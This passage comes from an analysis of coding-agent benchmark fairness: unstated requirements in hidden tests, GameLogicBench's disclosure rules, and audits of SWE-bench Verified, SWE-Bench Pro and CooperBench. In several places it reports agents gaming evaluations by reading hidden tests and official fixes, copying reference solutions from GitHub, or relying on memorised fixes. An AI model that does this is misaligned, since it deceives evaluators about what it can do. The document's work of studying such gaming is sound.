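Very large inputs can also add a speed requirement, because a correct program may be too slow to finish. Contest problems come with a time limit, but Xie and colleagues still didn't count timeouts when they counted faulty submissions. Whether a slow accepted program is faulty depends on what the problem's author intended, and they could no longer find that out. In an agent benchmark, a list of a million refunds may be legal, but a ten-second limit is an unstated rule if it isn't in the public task.

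### A parameter that is constant in every public example

The refund task's only public example has L = 100. Whether other limits are fair depends on the wording around the example.

| Wording in the public task | Hidden case with L = 250 | Hidden case with L = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| "Refunds of up to 100 are automatic." | unfair | unfair |
| "Read the limit L from the configuration file." | fair | doubtful |
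| The same, plus "L is a whole number from 1 to 1000." | fair | unfair |
| The same, plus "L is a whole number from 0 to 1000." | fair | fair |

With the first wording, 100 is part of the rule, so a program that hard-codes 100 is correct. The other three wordings make L a declared parameter, even though the agent has seen only one value. The direction of approach in Che and colleagues' climbing task is also a declared parameter, because the task description stated that it could vary, though the preview showed only one direction.

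Examples can also show that a parameter varies, even if the instruction doesn't mention it. If one public example has L = 100 and another has L = 250, the agent can see that the limit changes. It still can't tell whether L might be 0 or include cents, so the builder should keep hidden values similar to those shown or state a range.

The case is harder when the instruction doesn't say where the limit comes from, but the project has a configuration file with the line `refund_limit: 100`. People usually put a number in such a file because they expect to change it, and a careful agent will find it, so there is a good argument for testing with L = 250. One could still object that nothing told the agent to use the file. The builder can remove the doubt by adding to the instruction that the limit may change. The task stays nearly as hard, because the agent still has to find the setting and write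 a program that reads it.

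## How can a benchmark publish its rules and keep its scenarios secret?

Adding the sentence "the limit may change" to the refund task makes it only slightly easier, because the agent still doesn't know which limits the hidden tests use. Che and colleagues applied the same idea throughout GameLogicBench, their benchmark of game-programming tasks. Coding agents built the tasks from ideas that people had screened, so the researchers had to write down exactly what a task may reveal and what it must hold back. They published these instructions in full, and the instructions are detailed enough to show where the rules conflict.

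### Three layers of information

The agent under test receives a written description of the task, called the *brief*, and a game project with a preview of one example scenario. The builder assigns every fact about the task to one of three layers.

| Layer | Contents | Treatment | In the step-climbing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | what the game needs, its fixed rules, and the fact that each run has a new layout | must disclose | climb steps up to a set height, from any direction |
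| Situations | how hard the scored layouts are, and whether anything changes during a run | withhold | an approach from −X, with a wall above the height limit farther on |
| Scoring | how the judge, the program that decides the score, checks a run | never mention | the checks at each step of the simulation |

In the step-climbing task, the preview shows only one step, approached from +X. The scored case uses a new direction and includes a wall, but an agent could have prepared for both by reading the brief. The brief requires the character to climb steps "from whatever direction the character happens to travel", and it says that floors, steps and gaps vary from run to run. It also implies that the character must not climb taller walls, because it gives a maximum stair height, which would have no purpose if the character could exceed it.

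Che and colleagues disclose in the brief that layouts vary, rather than leaving agents to discover it. They chose this partly because scores would otherwise depend on whether an agent happened to read the right project file. Without the disclosure, failure would also be excusable, since nobody would have asked for code that works on other layouts.

*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a software feature over several stages, divides its materials more simply. The agent gets the starting code, the specifications and the software environment, while the reference code, hidden tests and validation records stay private. Another agent writes each specification while consulting the hidden tests, and people check that the two agree. This makes unstated rules less likely, because the writer can see what the tests enforce. But this division doesn't settle how much a specification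 should reveal about the situations in the tests, which GameLogicBench's middle layer is meant to do.

### Describing the game without describing the test

A brief in GameLogicBench may describe what the game needs, but it may not reveal how the judge works or tell the agent how to write the code. For example, it may state that an enemy has to reach its goal in whichever arena the game builds. Stating that the judge will use other arenas, or advising the agent to avoid hard-coded values, would break the rule. Reviewers search the brief and the visible project, including its comments, for both kinds of forbidden wording.

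The published brief for the step-climbing task breaks this ban by referring to the "evaluation worlds" and listing ways they vary. The slip can only help the agent, so it doesn't make the task unfair, but it shows that obvious violations can get past a written ban and a search for forbidden words.

Other wording rules keep the agent from misunderstanding the task. Builders must never tell it to keep working until the preview passes, because that would suggest that passing one example is the whole task. Most of the failing submissions that Che and colleagues rescored passed the preview, so an agent that followed this instruction would often stop too early.

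The brief must also name the files the agent delivers and make clear that the rest of the game must not change. Otherwise, an agent could reasonably solve a navigation problem by widening the doorway. If an agent scores zero because of a reasonable reading of the task, Che and colleagues treat that as a fault in the benchmark, and they don't allow a reviewer to dismiss it by saying the agent should have guessed.

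### The four fairness constraints

A benchmark builder who is allowed to keep scenarios secret could use them to test a requirement that isn't in the published rules. To prevent this, the instructions place four constraints on the scored scenarios.

The agent's code must receive the same kinds of information in the preview and in the scored scenarios. In the enemy navigation task, for example, the code gets the positions of the enemy and the goal, the enemy's radius, the time, and access to the game's physics and navigation map. A scored scenario can't depend on an alarm signal that the preview never supplied. If the code reads the map once and its stored copy goes out of date, the fault is in the code rather than the interface, because the code could have read the map at every step.

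A correct solution must also pass without knowing the scenarios in advance, choosing each action from only the current state of the game. Builders check this by running their reference solution, which is weak evidence if the person or agent who wrote it already knew the scenarios. The evidence is better when builders create a task by removing code from an existing project, as they did for step-climbing, because the instructions then call for the original code as the reference solution, and its author wrote it without knowing the tests. If that code passes, the tests accept at least one independently written solution, but this doesn't show that an agent can reconstruct the behaviour from the remaining code.

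Scored scenarios can be harder than the preview, but they can't add a functional requirement. They can have narrower corridors, more targets and events that occur during the run. If the brief and the preview involve only walking, a scored scenario can't require the character to swim.

Benchmark builders must disclose the rules that govern scored scenarios, but they may keep the scenarios themselves secret. A scored scenario can include something absent from the preview if its rules are disclosed and the code can observe it through the same interface. In one task, the agent programs a guard that watches for intruders. According to the brief, towers can block the guard's view, and the code receives a list of towers, which is empty if there are none. A scored yard with a tower is therefore fair, even if the preview has none. Fog that blocked the guard's view would be unfair, because neither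 the brief nor the interface includes it.

This distinction resembles Du and colleagues' rule that a benchmark may hide test instances but not requirements. The condition about the interface is a useful addition for programs that run over time, because a guard's code could include the rule that fog blocks the view and still fail if it had no way to detect the fog.

The instructions also ban decoy rules. Every rule in the brief must apply in at least one scenario that the task runs, so a builder can't hide the important rules among irrelevant ones. The ban makes the scenarios slightly less secret, because an agent that knew about it could infer from the paragraph on towers that at least one scenario contains a tower, though not where it stands.

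### Tracing every fact the judge uses

The constraints don't help if the judge relies on a number that the agent has no way to learn. Before building one of the larger tasks, the designer therefore lists every constant, rule and timing convention behind the judge's checks and looks for each one in the material the agent can read. What happens next depends on where the fact is:

- If the project's code contains the fact, the designer leaves it out of the brief and records where the agent can find it.
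- If only the brief contains it, the designer moves it into the project where possible, for example as a constant or a table of data.
- If the fact disappeared from the project when the builder removed the original code, the designer puts it in the brief as a short factual sentence.

If a check depends on a fact found in neither place, the designer has to disclose the fact or change the check, and the instructions allow no exceptions.

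The brief for the step-climbing task states that the game waits 0.1 seconds after the character loses contact with the ground before treating it as falling. This delay lets the character step off a small ledge smoothly. The brief needs to disclose the number because an experienced programmer might guess that there is a delay but couldn't derive its length, just as nobody could derive the 30-day account rule in the refund task.

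The guard task shows why the search has to cover ordinary words too. The guard must come within 130 units of a visible intruder "promptly", and the judge needs a deadline to decide whether it did. The brief doesn't give one, so the project must contain it, perhaps in the preview code that reports intruders the guard failed to confront.

Moving facts from the brief into the project makes them harder to find. This is meant to keep the task difficult, because Che and colleagues want agents in real projects to learn the required behaviour by reading the surrounding code. The step-climbing brief openly tells the agent to do this. A rule can therefore be public without being in the brief, but the test is fair only if the code supports a single answer.

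The builders never ask someone unfamiliar with a task to write a solution from the public material alone. They argue that such an attempt would usually fail because the tasks are hard, and that they would learn nothing from the failure. But a reviewer could check whether the attempt failed because of a programming mistake or because the brief left out a fact that the designer, who already knew it, hadn't noticed was missing.

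### A door that closes during the run

The instructions describe a navigation task in which a door closes while the enemy is crossing the arena. Suppose one program plans a route at the start and follows it to the end, while another checks at every step that its route is still open. Both reach the goal if the arena stays fixed. If a door on the route closes halfway through the run, the first program hits it and fails, because touching a wall ends the run. The second finds another route. The brief given to the programmers did not mention that a door could close.

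Che and colleagues deliberately don't tell the agent that the door closes. Earlier versions of the visible project revealed this in a setting for the closing door and in a comment about the obstacle that the judge adds during the run. The researchers removed such traces because, in their view, telling an agent that the door closes amounts to telling it to replan at every step, which is the skill they want to test. They can also argue that both requirements the judge enforces, reaching the goal and not touching walls, are public, and that the closing door only makes them harder to meet.

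But whether walls can move during play is also a fact about how the game works. The published brief for enemy navigation says that walls and doorways differ "from one play to the next", which most readers would take to mean that they stay put within a play. The interface also has a setup function that runs once before the first step, which is a natural place to plan a route. If the arena stays fixed, a program that plans once is correct for every arena the brief describes. A test that closes a door during play then enforces an unstated rule, and because the builders cleared the traces of it from the project, the agent has no chance to discover it.

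The game calls the agent's code at every step and lets it query the map each time, but this is only a weak hint that the map may change. The enemy moves at every step, so the game would have to call the code repeatedly even if the walls stayed fixed.

The step-climbing task suggests that so much secrecy isn't necessary. Its brief states that other parts of the game can change the character's gait, stance and rotation mode "at any moment while the character is moving", but it doesn't give the timing or order of the changes. A navigation brief could similarly publish the rule "Doors can open and close during play" without revealing which door closes or when.

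An experiment could compare agents' scores with and without that sentence. If the scores barely differed, secrecy would add almost nothing and the builder could safely publish the sentence. A large difference would be harder to interpret, because Che and colleagues could say that the sentence gave away the answer, and a critic could say that it supplied a missing requirement.

To settle that disagreement, the builder would also need to know how competent readers understand the original brief. The builder could ask several game programmers who hadn't seen the scored scenarios to read the public task and say whether a door might close during play. The hidden case would be unfair if most of them ruled that out, however natural it seemed to its designer, but if most expected it, the case would be a fair one that careless agents fail. The paper mentions evidence about leaks but reports neither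 a comparison of scores nor such a survey.

Until someone runs such a check, the wording of the published brief supports the critics' view. Disclosure would also leave plenty to test, since the program would still have to notice the closed door, find another route and get round the corners without touching them. A builder might instead want to test whether agents anticipate changes that nobody has mentioned. That is legitimate to measure, but anticipation is a different skill from navigation, and a score that combines the two should come with an explanation.

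### When the full rule is nearly the solution

Che and colleagues have stopped building tasks that ask for a *pure function* because, they argue, nobody can make such a task both fair and hard. A pure function is code whose output depends only on its current input, not on earlier events. The refund rule is an example. To be fair, the builder must publish that a refund is automatic when a ≤ L, and a programmer can translate that almost word for word into `return a <= L`. Hidden tests can use new input values, but the published rule already determines the output for all of them.

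The builders tried to fix such tasks by removing hints and worked explanations while keeping the rules. They also tried withdrawing the example tests and deleting the paragraph that agents could translate directly into the answer. Neither fix worked. They now check whether the correct answer to each planned task follows from the brief in one step. If it does, the designer has to change what the task tests, keep it as an easy task that does little to separate strong agents from weak ones, or drop it.

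The argument is convincing for short rules but doesn't extend to all pure functions, because a specification can determine every output and still be very hard to implement. A compiler just turns one text into another, yet the coding agents that Zhao and colleagues asked to write one from a full specification did badly. Programming contests also rely on problems that state exactly what to compute but are hard to solve. Che and colleagues allow for this by accepting functions whose parts interact in complicated ways, so their ban in effect covers only rules that a programmer can copy out.

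For other tasks, they prefer to make the correct answer depend on what happened earlier in the run. A builder could adapt the refund task this way by letting the limit change while requests wait in a queue, and stating that each request keeps the limit that applied when the customer made it. Suppose a customer requests a refund of 80 while L = 100, and the limit falls to 50 before the program reaches the request. The refund should be automatic, but a program that looks up the limit only when it processes the request will send the refund for approval.

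The public task can include both the fact that the limit changes and the rule for choosing between the old and new values. The hidden tests still set when the limit changes and how many requests are waiting. This version is only a little harder than the original, but the added difficulty comes from keeping track of several requests, not from guessing.

A designer who asks whether an answer follows too directly from the brief may be tempted to delete a fact from the brief, because that is the quickest fix. Doing so makes the task both harder and less fair. The search for every fact the judge's checks rely on should catch a deleted constant, but it is less likely to catch a deleted assumption, such as whether doors can move, because the designer may regard that as part of the situation and never list it.

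### Protecting the scenarios and admitting the tasks

The builders keep the scenarios secret by running the judge in a separate environment without network access. They add the scored scenarios only after the agent has finished. If the agent changed any part of the game outside its assigned files, the judge's own files replace that part. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* recommends similar separation after describing the agent that found the official fix and hidden tests in a readable folder.

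Secret scenarios don't protect a solution that is already public. Twenty of the tasks come from open-source games whose original code is online. When Che and colleagues gave five combinations of a model and an agent program open internet access on the real-project tasks, four retrieved the original source and scored higher than they had offline. The main results therefore come from runs without internet access.

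The builders started with roughly 200 ideas, of which 122 got through construction, testing and review by an independent agent. That agent works from the acceptance standard alone, without the designer's reasoning, and repeats every test run because reported results had differed from measured ones more than once. Three people then made the final decision and admitted 72 tasks. They could reject a task for being too easy or duplicating another, so the 50 they rejected were not necessarily unfair.

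Overall solve rates ranged from 16.67% to 52.78%. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the highest rate. It solved 61.90% of the tasks with one isolated mechanic, 53.57% of those that combine several mechanics, and 43.48% of those set in larger projects. These rates come from single attempts, so small differences between them mean little. For example, Qwen-3.8-Max in Claude Code solved 62.50% of the tasks at least once in three attempts but only 27.78% all three times.

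In 74.3% of the failed scenarios, the submitted code ran but broke required behaviour. Another 17.2% had no solution that the judge could assess, and Che and colleagues classify the remaining 8.5% as nonviable computations. The agents passed 88.75% of the scenarios that test correct use of the game engine's clock and other systems, but between 53% and 59% of those that test timing, navigation or decisions that must hold over several frames.

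We would expect this pattern if agents understand the tools but misapply the published rules in harder situations. But unstated rules could produce some of the same failures, because a program that walks into a door it had no reason to expect also runs but breaks required behaviour. The paper groups its results by seven kinds of skill, and none isolates the scenarios with undisclosed changes during a run. Separate figures for these disputed scenarios would show how much of the 74.3% depends on them.

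## What happens when hidden tests enforce rules the task never stated?

GameLogicBench keeps the closing door secret on purpose. But in software repair benchmarks, unstated rules usually get into the hidden tests by accident. Several audits since 2024 have tried to count them. Their figures range from about 15% to 68% of tasks, largely because the auditors looked at different tasks and counted different faults.

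### Tests written for one particular fix

SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 public Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each task begins with an *issue*, a bug report or request. The project's developers responded with a *pull request*, a proposed change that contains new code and new tests. The agent sees only the issue and the old code, and is scored on the developers' tests.

The developers wrote those tests to check their own change, so they had no reason to allow for other solutions. They knew what they had named each function and what else they had altered, which the person who filed the issue usually did not know.

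OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that a function accepts a setting called `copy` but ignores it, and asks whether they have missed something. A natural fix would make the function obey the setting. The developers decided to retire the setting instead, so the hidden test requires a warning in their exact words, including two version numbers. They chose those words in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't read.

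In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI used the most severe rating. By that standard, 61.1% of the tasks had tests that might reject valid solutions, and 38.3% had descriptions that were too vague. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other faults and admitted that the filter was probably overzealous, since one developer's objection was enough to remove a task.

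SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the tasks that passed the screening. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of them, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. OpenAI ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked every fault they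 reported.

The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The table lists the shares OpenAI published and the task counts calculated from them.

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *Narrow tests*, which accept only one of several correct implementations | 35.5% | 49 |
| *Wide tests*, which check behaviour the description did not ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

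OpenAI's example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pyreverse, a pylint tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, to read type hints, so that a parameter written as `a: str = None` appears in the diagram as a string. The developers' solution added a helper function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, and the agent can't find it in the project because the function didn't exist before the fix.

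The hidden test file nevertheless imports `get_annotation` by name. If Python can't find the function, it stops with an error before running any test in the file. An agent could produce perfect diagrams and still fail because it named its helper something else, or didn't need one.

The wide example comes from sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics. Its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` finds numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, with a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17, both 0⁵ and a leave a remainder of 0, so the function should return 0 but doesn't.

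The developers' pull request fixed this problem and two others reported in separate issues. Its summary mentions support for composite moduli, where p is not prime. The hidden tests cover all three fixes, but the task description contains only the issue about the missing root. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

### Why 59.4% is not a rate for all 500 tasks

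OpenAI audited these 138 tasks because a strong model kept failing them. Unfair tests fail even sound work, so tasks chosen this way will have a higher share of unfair tests than the benchmark as a whole. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* nevertheless reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. That would be 297 tasks, but the audit found 82 flawed tasks.

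Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If the engineers judged them correctly, the true share is at least that high, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. Even a task that o3 solved every time could have an unfair test, because the model may have guessed or remembered the unstated detail.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated how common this problem is across the whole benchmark. They gave two language models the description and tests of each task and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models answered no for 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. One of these tasks is to stop a date field in Django, a framework for building websites, from crashing when somebody enters an enormous year. The test requires the field to return the exact text "0-0-0". A fix that returns what the user typed, as the field already does for other invalid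 dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

Aggarwal and Hu tested the two models on 206 tasks that earlier evidence had classified. Together, the models flagged 89% of the unfair tasks and 4% of the sound ones. But most of the 206 were clear cases, on which all three of OpenAI's original reviewers had agreed. The two models agreed less often across the full benchmark, which suggests that they make more mistakes on borderline tasks. Even so, 23% is a much better estimate for the whole benchmark than 59.4%.

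### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI advised other developers to report scores on SWE-Bench Pro instead of SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI had designed the newer benchmark as a successor. On its *SWE-Bench Pro* page, Scale Labs, the company's research arm, criticizes earlier benchmarks for removing ambiguous issues. SWE-Bench Pro therefore adds written requirements and a description of new interfaces to each problem statement, which should prevent surprises such as `get_annotation`.

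OpenAI withdrew its advice in July after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter examined the 731 public tasks and models' attempts to solve them, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. AI agents investigated each one inside the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarizes the share of broken tasks as about 30%.

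Unlike 59.4%, this figure refers to the whole public benchmark, though it misses any fault that the filter overlooked. It also covers more than unfair tests. OpenAI sorted the faults into four main categories:

- Overly strict tests enforce implementation details that the task doesn't state. OpenAI had called these narrow tests in February.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a reader could not reasonably infer. In February, OpenAI had classed these faults under wide tests.
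- Low-coverage tests let incomplete work pass.
- Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Low-coverage tests can accept incorrect solutions, so tasks with this as their main fault need to be subtracted from any estimate of how often the benchmark rejects good work. The engineers judged low coverage to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

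Hidden tests that contradict the instructions can be worse for a careful agent than tests that enforce unstated rules. One task asks for code that writes entries in a table of contents. The instructions specify the spacing character by character and show examples with one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two. An agent that copies the examples will fail, while one that gets the spacing wrong might pass.

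Other estimates for SWE-Bench Pro fall on both sides of OpenAI's. An independent audit of the whole public set, posted online, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24%, counting ambiguous tasks and narrow tests. Aggarwal and Hu's two models flagged 258 tasks, or 35%. These models did not have access to the project's code, so they may have flagged details that an agent could have settled by reading it. OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to the code for this reason. Aggarwal and Hu also had no SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be sound, so they could not measure how often their models wrongly flagged sound tasks.

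Scale AI has since revised the benchmark with Reflection AI. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's estimate in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* and don't dispute it. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, a total of 66%. However, about half of these 480 tasks had faults in the grading software or its environment. Unstated requirements were the main fault in 141 tasks, or 19% of the 731, and direct contradictions were the main fault in another 15.

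In one task, from a security scanner called vuls, the original instructions were to use the name of an application's folder if no other name was available. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample", because the developers' code removes the ".app" ending. The revised instructions require the program to remove it. Most of the other repairs to unstated requirements are also short additions, such as an exact value or the order of a list. Dan and colleagues discarded a task if its tests depended on how the developers happened to write their code, because stating that would have given away the solution.

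Without internet access, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, so nearly all of them can be passed. The score doesn't show how much the model relied on memory. It also can't be compared directly with the 80.3% OpenAI reported as the best score on the original set, because both the models and the grading had changed.

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. This would remove the mismatch between old issues and old tests, but people who write tasks from scratch also leave things out. *TestJack* classed the prompts of 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, one such benchmark, as underspecified. A gap in the prompt is only unfair if the official tests reject all but one way of filling it, and in at least one of those tasks, solutions based on either reading of the prompt pass.

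### CooperBench and its auditors

CooperBench tests whether coding agents can work together. Each item is a pair of features for the same existing project, and the agents pass only if their combined code passes the hidden tests for both. Du and colleagues audited all 652 pairs, excluding 183 and keeping 469. Because the same feature can appear in many pairs, 38 separate faults accounted for all the exclusions.

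| Reason for exclusion | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The tests require an interface, internal structure or kind of input that the task never published | 34 |
| The tests require an exact form of output that the task never published | 20 |
| The task leaves some behaviour open, and the tests accept only one choice | 67 |
| The task and the tests contradict each other | 48 |
| The two features, or their tests, are incompatible | 14 |

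On a strict count, unpublished requirements account for the first two rows, or 54 pairs. In one of these tasks, an agent must add error handling to click, a library for command-line programs. The tests accept only the message "Editing failed", which appears in no public document, and this fault spoils 11 pairs.

The third row brings the total to 121 pairs, about two-thirds of the exclusions. It includes the YAML requirement, which affects three pairs and is plainly unpublished. Most of the row is more debatable. For example, another click task requires a `ValueError` when a batch size is negative. It doesn't specify the error for a batch size that is not a multiple of the required number, but the tests require `TypeError`. A programmer would have good reason to use `ValueError` for both.

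Du and colleagues ran the audit while using CooperBench to score Relic, their own system for organising teams of agents. The exclusions changed Relic's position relative to Team, the strongest earlier system in their comparison.

| Pairs included | Relic | Team |
|---|---|---|
| All 616 pairs on which Relic had an official result | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 535 pairs, without those that had definite defects | 71.6% | 70.7% |
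| 469 pairs, after all exclusions | 79.1% | 74.4% |

Relic goes from slightly behind Team to clearly ahead. Between the first row and the last, its passes fall from 388 to 371, while Team's fall from 391 to 349. This could mean Relic followed the public instructions and lost points unfairly. But auditors who can see which pairs their own system fails are also likely to find the faults that hurt it most.

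Du and colleagues reduced this risk by publishing every fault and excluding every pair that a fault affected, whether or not Relic had passed it. In a smaller comparison of 48 pairs, the audit removed one that Relic had passed and both of its rivals had failed. The three earlier systems also stayed in the same order at every stage.

Even so, Relic leads by 0.9 points, or five pairs, when only the definite defects are excluded. Most of the final lead depends on decisions about ambiguous tasks that another auditor could reasonably have made differently. A second review of those tasks by people who had not seen the results would show whether the larger lead holds up. The two systems also used different language models, Claude Opus 4.6 for Relic and GPT-5.5 for Team, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how the agents were organised.

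### Correct work that fails

Aggarwal and Hu measured how much good work the tests in SWE-bench Verified reject. The top 30 public submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks tended to be harder, but the gap in solve rates was more than 50 percentage points at every level of estimated difficulty.

A low score doesn't prove that the failed work was correct, so Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the requirements that seemed unfair. They then ran the new tests on 2,186 code changes that had failed the originals, and 61% passed. If all the changes that passed were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, raising its score by as much as 12 percentage points.

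But looser tests can accept wrong solutions. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the changes that had failed those tasks then passed. Some of the 61% are probably wrong too, so a gain of 12 points is likely an overestimate. The difference between 61% and 29% is still good evidence that many of the rejected fixes worked.

### Why memorised fixes have an advantage

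A capable agent can pass a fair test without having seen the official solution. To pass the pylint test, it must also come up with the name `get_annotation`, and the surest way to do that is to have read the developers' code. SWE-bench uses public projects, which many companies include in their training data, so unfair tests can favour a model that has memorised a fix over one that works out an equally good fix.

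OpenAI found an apparent case of this in a Django task that requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly request. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and wrote that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. In total, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

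OpenAI then looked more widely for memorised material. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, official fix and tests, and had it prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced official fixes or specific wording from some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number.

These tests show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how often they needed that memory to pass. Some of the 31 surprising passes could be lucky guesses, or the tasks may have been less impossible than OpenAI thought. Agents may also pass because they share the developers' habits. Aggarwal and Hu's models flagged four tasks that had been classed as sound on earlier evidence, because the tests required arbitrary details such as an exact error message. Nearly all the top submissions passed those tasks anyway. The agents may have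 remembered the details or made the most common choice.

Comparing a model's pass rates on tasks created before and after its training ended would help separate these explanations. If memory matters most where tests are unfair, the pass rate should fall further on newer unfair tasks than on newer fair ones. If shared habits explain the passes, both rates should fall by about the same amount.

An agent can also look up the official fix. While preparing the revised SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 probably include both fair tasks that were too hard for the model and tasks with unstated rules.

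Such copying can distort rankings. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. After the firm replaced it with DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so copying may explain only part of the shift.

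### Stalled scores and uninformative failures

Unfair tests can also make progress appear to stop. If models could not pass any of the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time of OpenAI's audit was 80.9%, so even a much better model could have scored only slightly higher. A model could still exceed this limit by guessing or remembering unstated details, but gains near or above it would depend increasingly on doing so.

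Broken tasks can keep scores flat and exaggerate a lack of progress, but even a large share of them doesn't always have this effect. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, although OpenAI considered about 30% of those tasks broken. The top-scoring model failed fewer than 20% of the tasks, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete work, and models could pass others by guessing, remembering or copying the expected details. Scores can therefore rise even when some of a benchmark's tests are unfair.

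When an agent fails an unfair test, researchers also learn little about what it did wrong. In the sympy task, an agent that repairs the missing root and one that does nothing both get a zero. Reporting a separate result for each of the three fixes could distinguish them. In the pylint task, even the detailed log doesn't help, because the import error stops every test in the file before it can check a diagram.

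## Is an unstated requirement fair if a competent person would infer it?

No agent could infer the name `get_annotation` from a request for better diagrams. But people also leave requirements out because they seem too obvious to write down. An *implied requirement* is one that the task doesn't state but that a competent reader might infer. In the refund task, an example could be that the program mustn't pay automatically when the configuration file sets the limit L to "none".

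Benchmark builders disagree about whether hidden tests may enforce unstated requirements that a competent person would infer. Du and colleagues prohibit hidden requirements. Under a similar rule, the reviewing agent in *BackendForge* removed 113 candidate tests, most often because they were based on an overinterpretation of the task, made unsupported assertions or concerned a gap in the written specification. OpenAI was more lenient in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, objecting to a missing requirement only if a reader could not reasonably infer it.

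### A copy of Git that writes outside its folder

Gabor, in *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, argues that builders should leave some requirements unsaid. He asked GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of Git, the program developers use to record versions of their code. The program it wrote passed a simple set of hidden tests, but on closer inspection he found four problems. Two broke explicit instructions, so new tests could fairly check them, and one was a defensible design choice. The fourth was that the program could commit and modify files outside the repository, the folder it is supposed to manage. Someone who opened a stranger's repository with it might lose files elsewhere on the computer.

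The instructions didn't forbid this, and Gabor, who audits benchmarks, says he would mark a test for it as too strict. But he also dislikes the usual fix of adding a sentence that forbids it. Once the instructions point out every constraint and edge case, the task measures only whether an agent can follow instructions and write code. A developer who needed all those warnings would be much less useful. Gabor thinks this partly explains why agents' gains on benchmarks don't always carry over to real work.

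He then tried a stronger model, GPT-5.2-codex, which did better on average but still let files escape in 75% of its runs. He says he ran it "a couple times", so the figure may mean three runs out of four.

There is better evidence that code can pass tests without being usable. METR (2025) gave agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote working code that the projects couldn't use as it stood because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. METR (2026) had maintainers review code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, and the maintainers would not have merged many of them. However, much of what maintainers expect, such as a project's formatting rules, is in files that an agent can read. A benchmark could fairly grade those expectations without repeating them in the instruction.

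It is less clear that the escape problem would be obvious to every developer. One reader replied to Gabor that a reasonable person might want the protection eventually but leave it out of a first version, especially without knowing what the program was for. The reader expected agents to do much better if the instructions said that the code was for a large business. This would be easy to test, and it suggests a compromise in which a builder tells the agent how careful to be without naming the fault to avoid.

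An agent asked to imitate Git could also infer the requirement from the real program's known behaviour, since Git refuses to add files from outside the repository. The word "minimal" weakens this argument, because the agent could take it as permission to leave out some of that behaviour.

### Security that the task never mentions

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested unstated security requirements on a much larger scale. They took 150 known vulnerabilities from real software, removed the code around each one and asked agents to rewrite it. Each vulnerability produced three tasks, in which the agent had to replace a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project, for a total of 450. The task descriptions specify what the code should do but never mention security. One hidden test suite checks that the code works, and another attacks it.

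Six models wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%, and the others did so for 16.4% to 24.7%.

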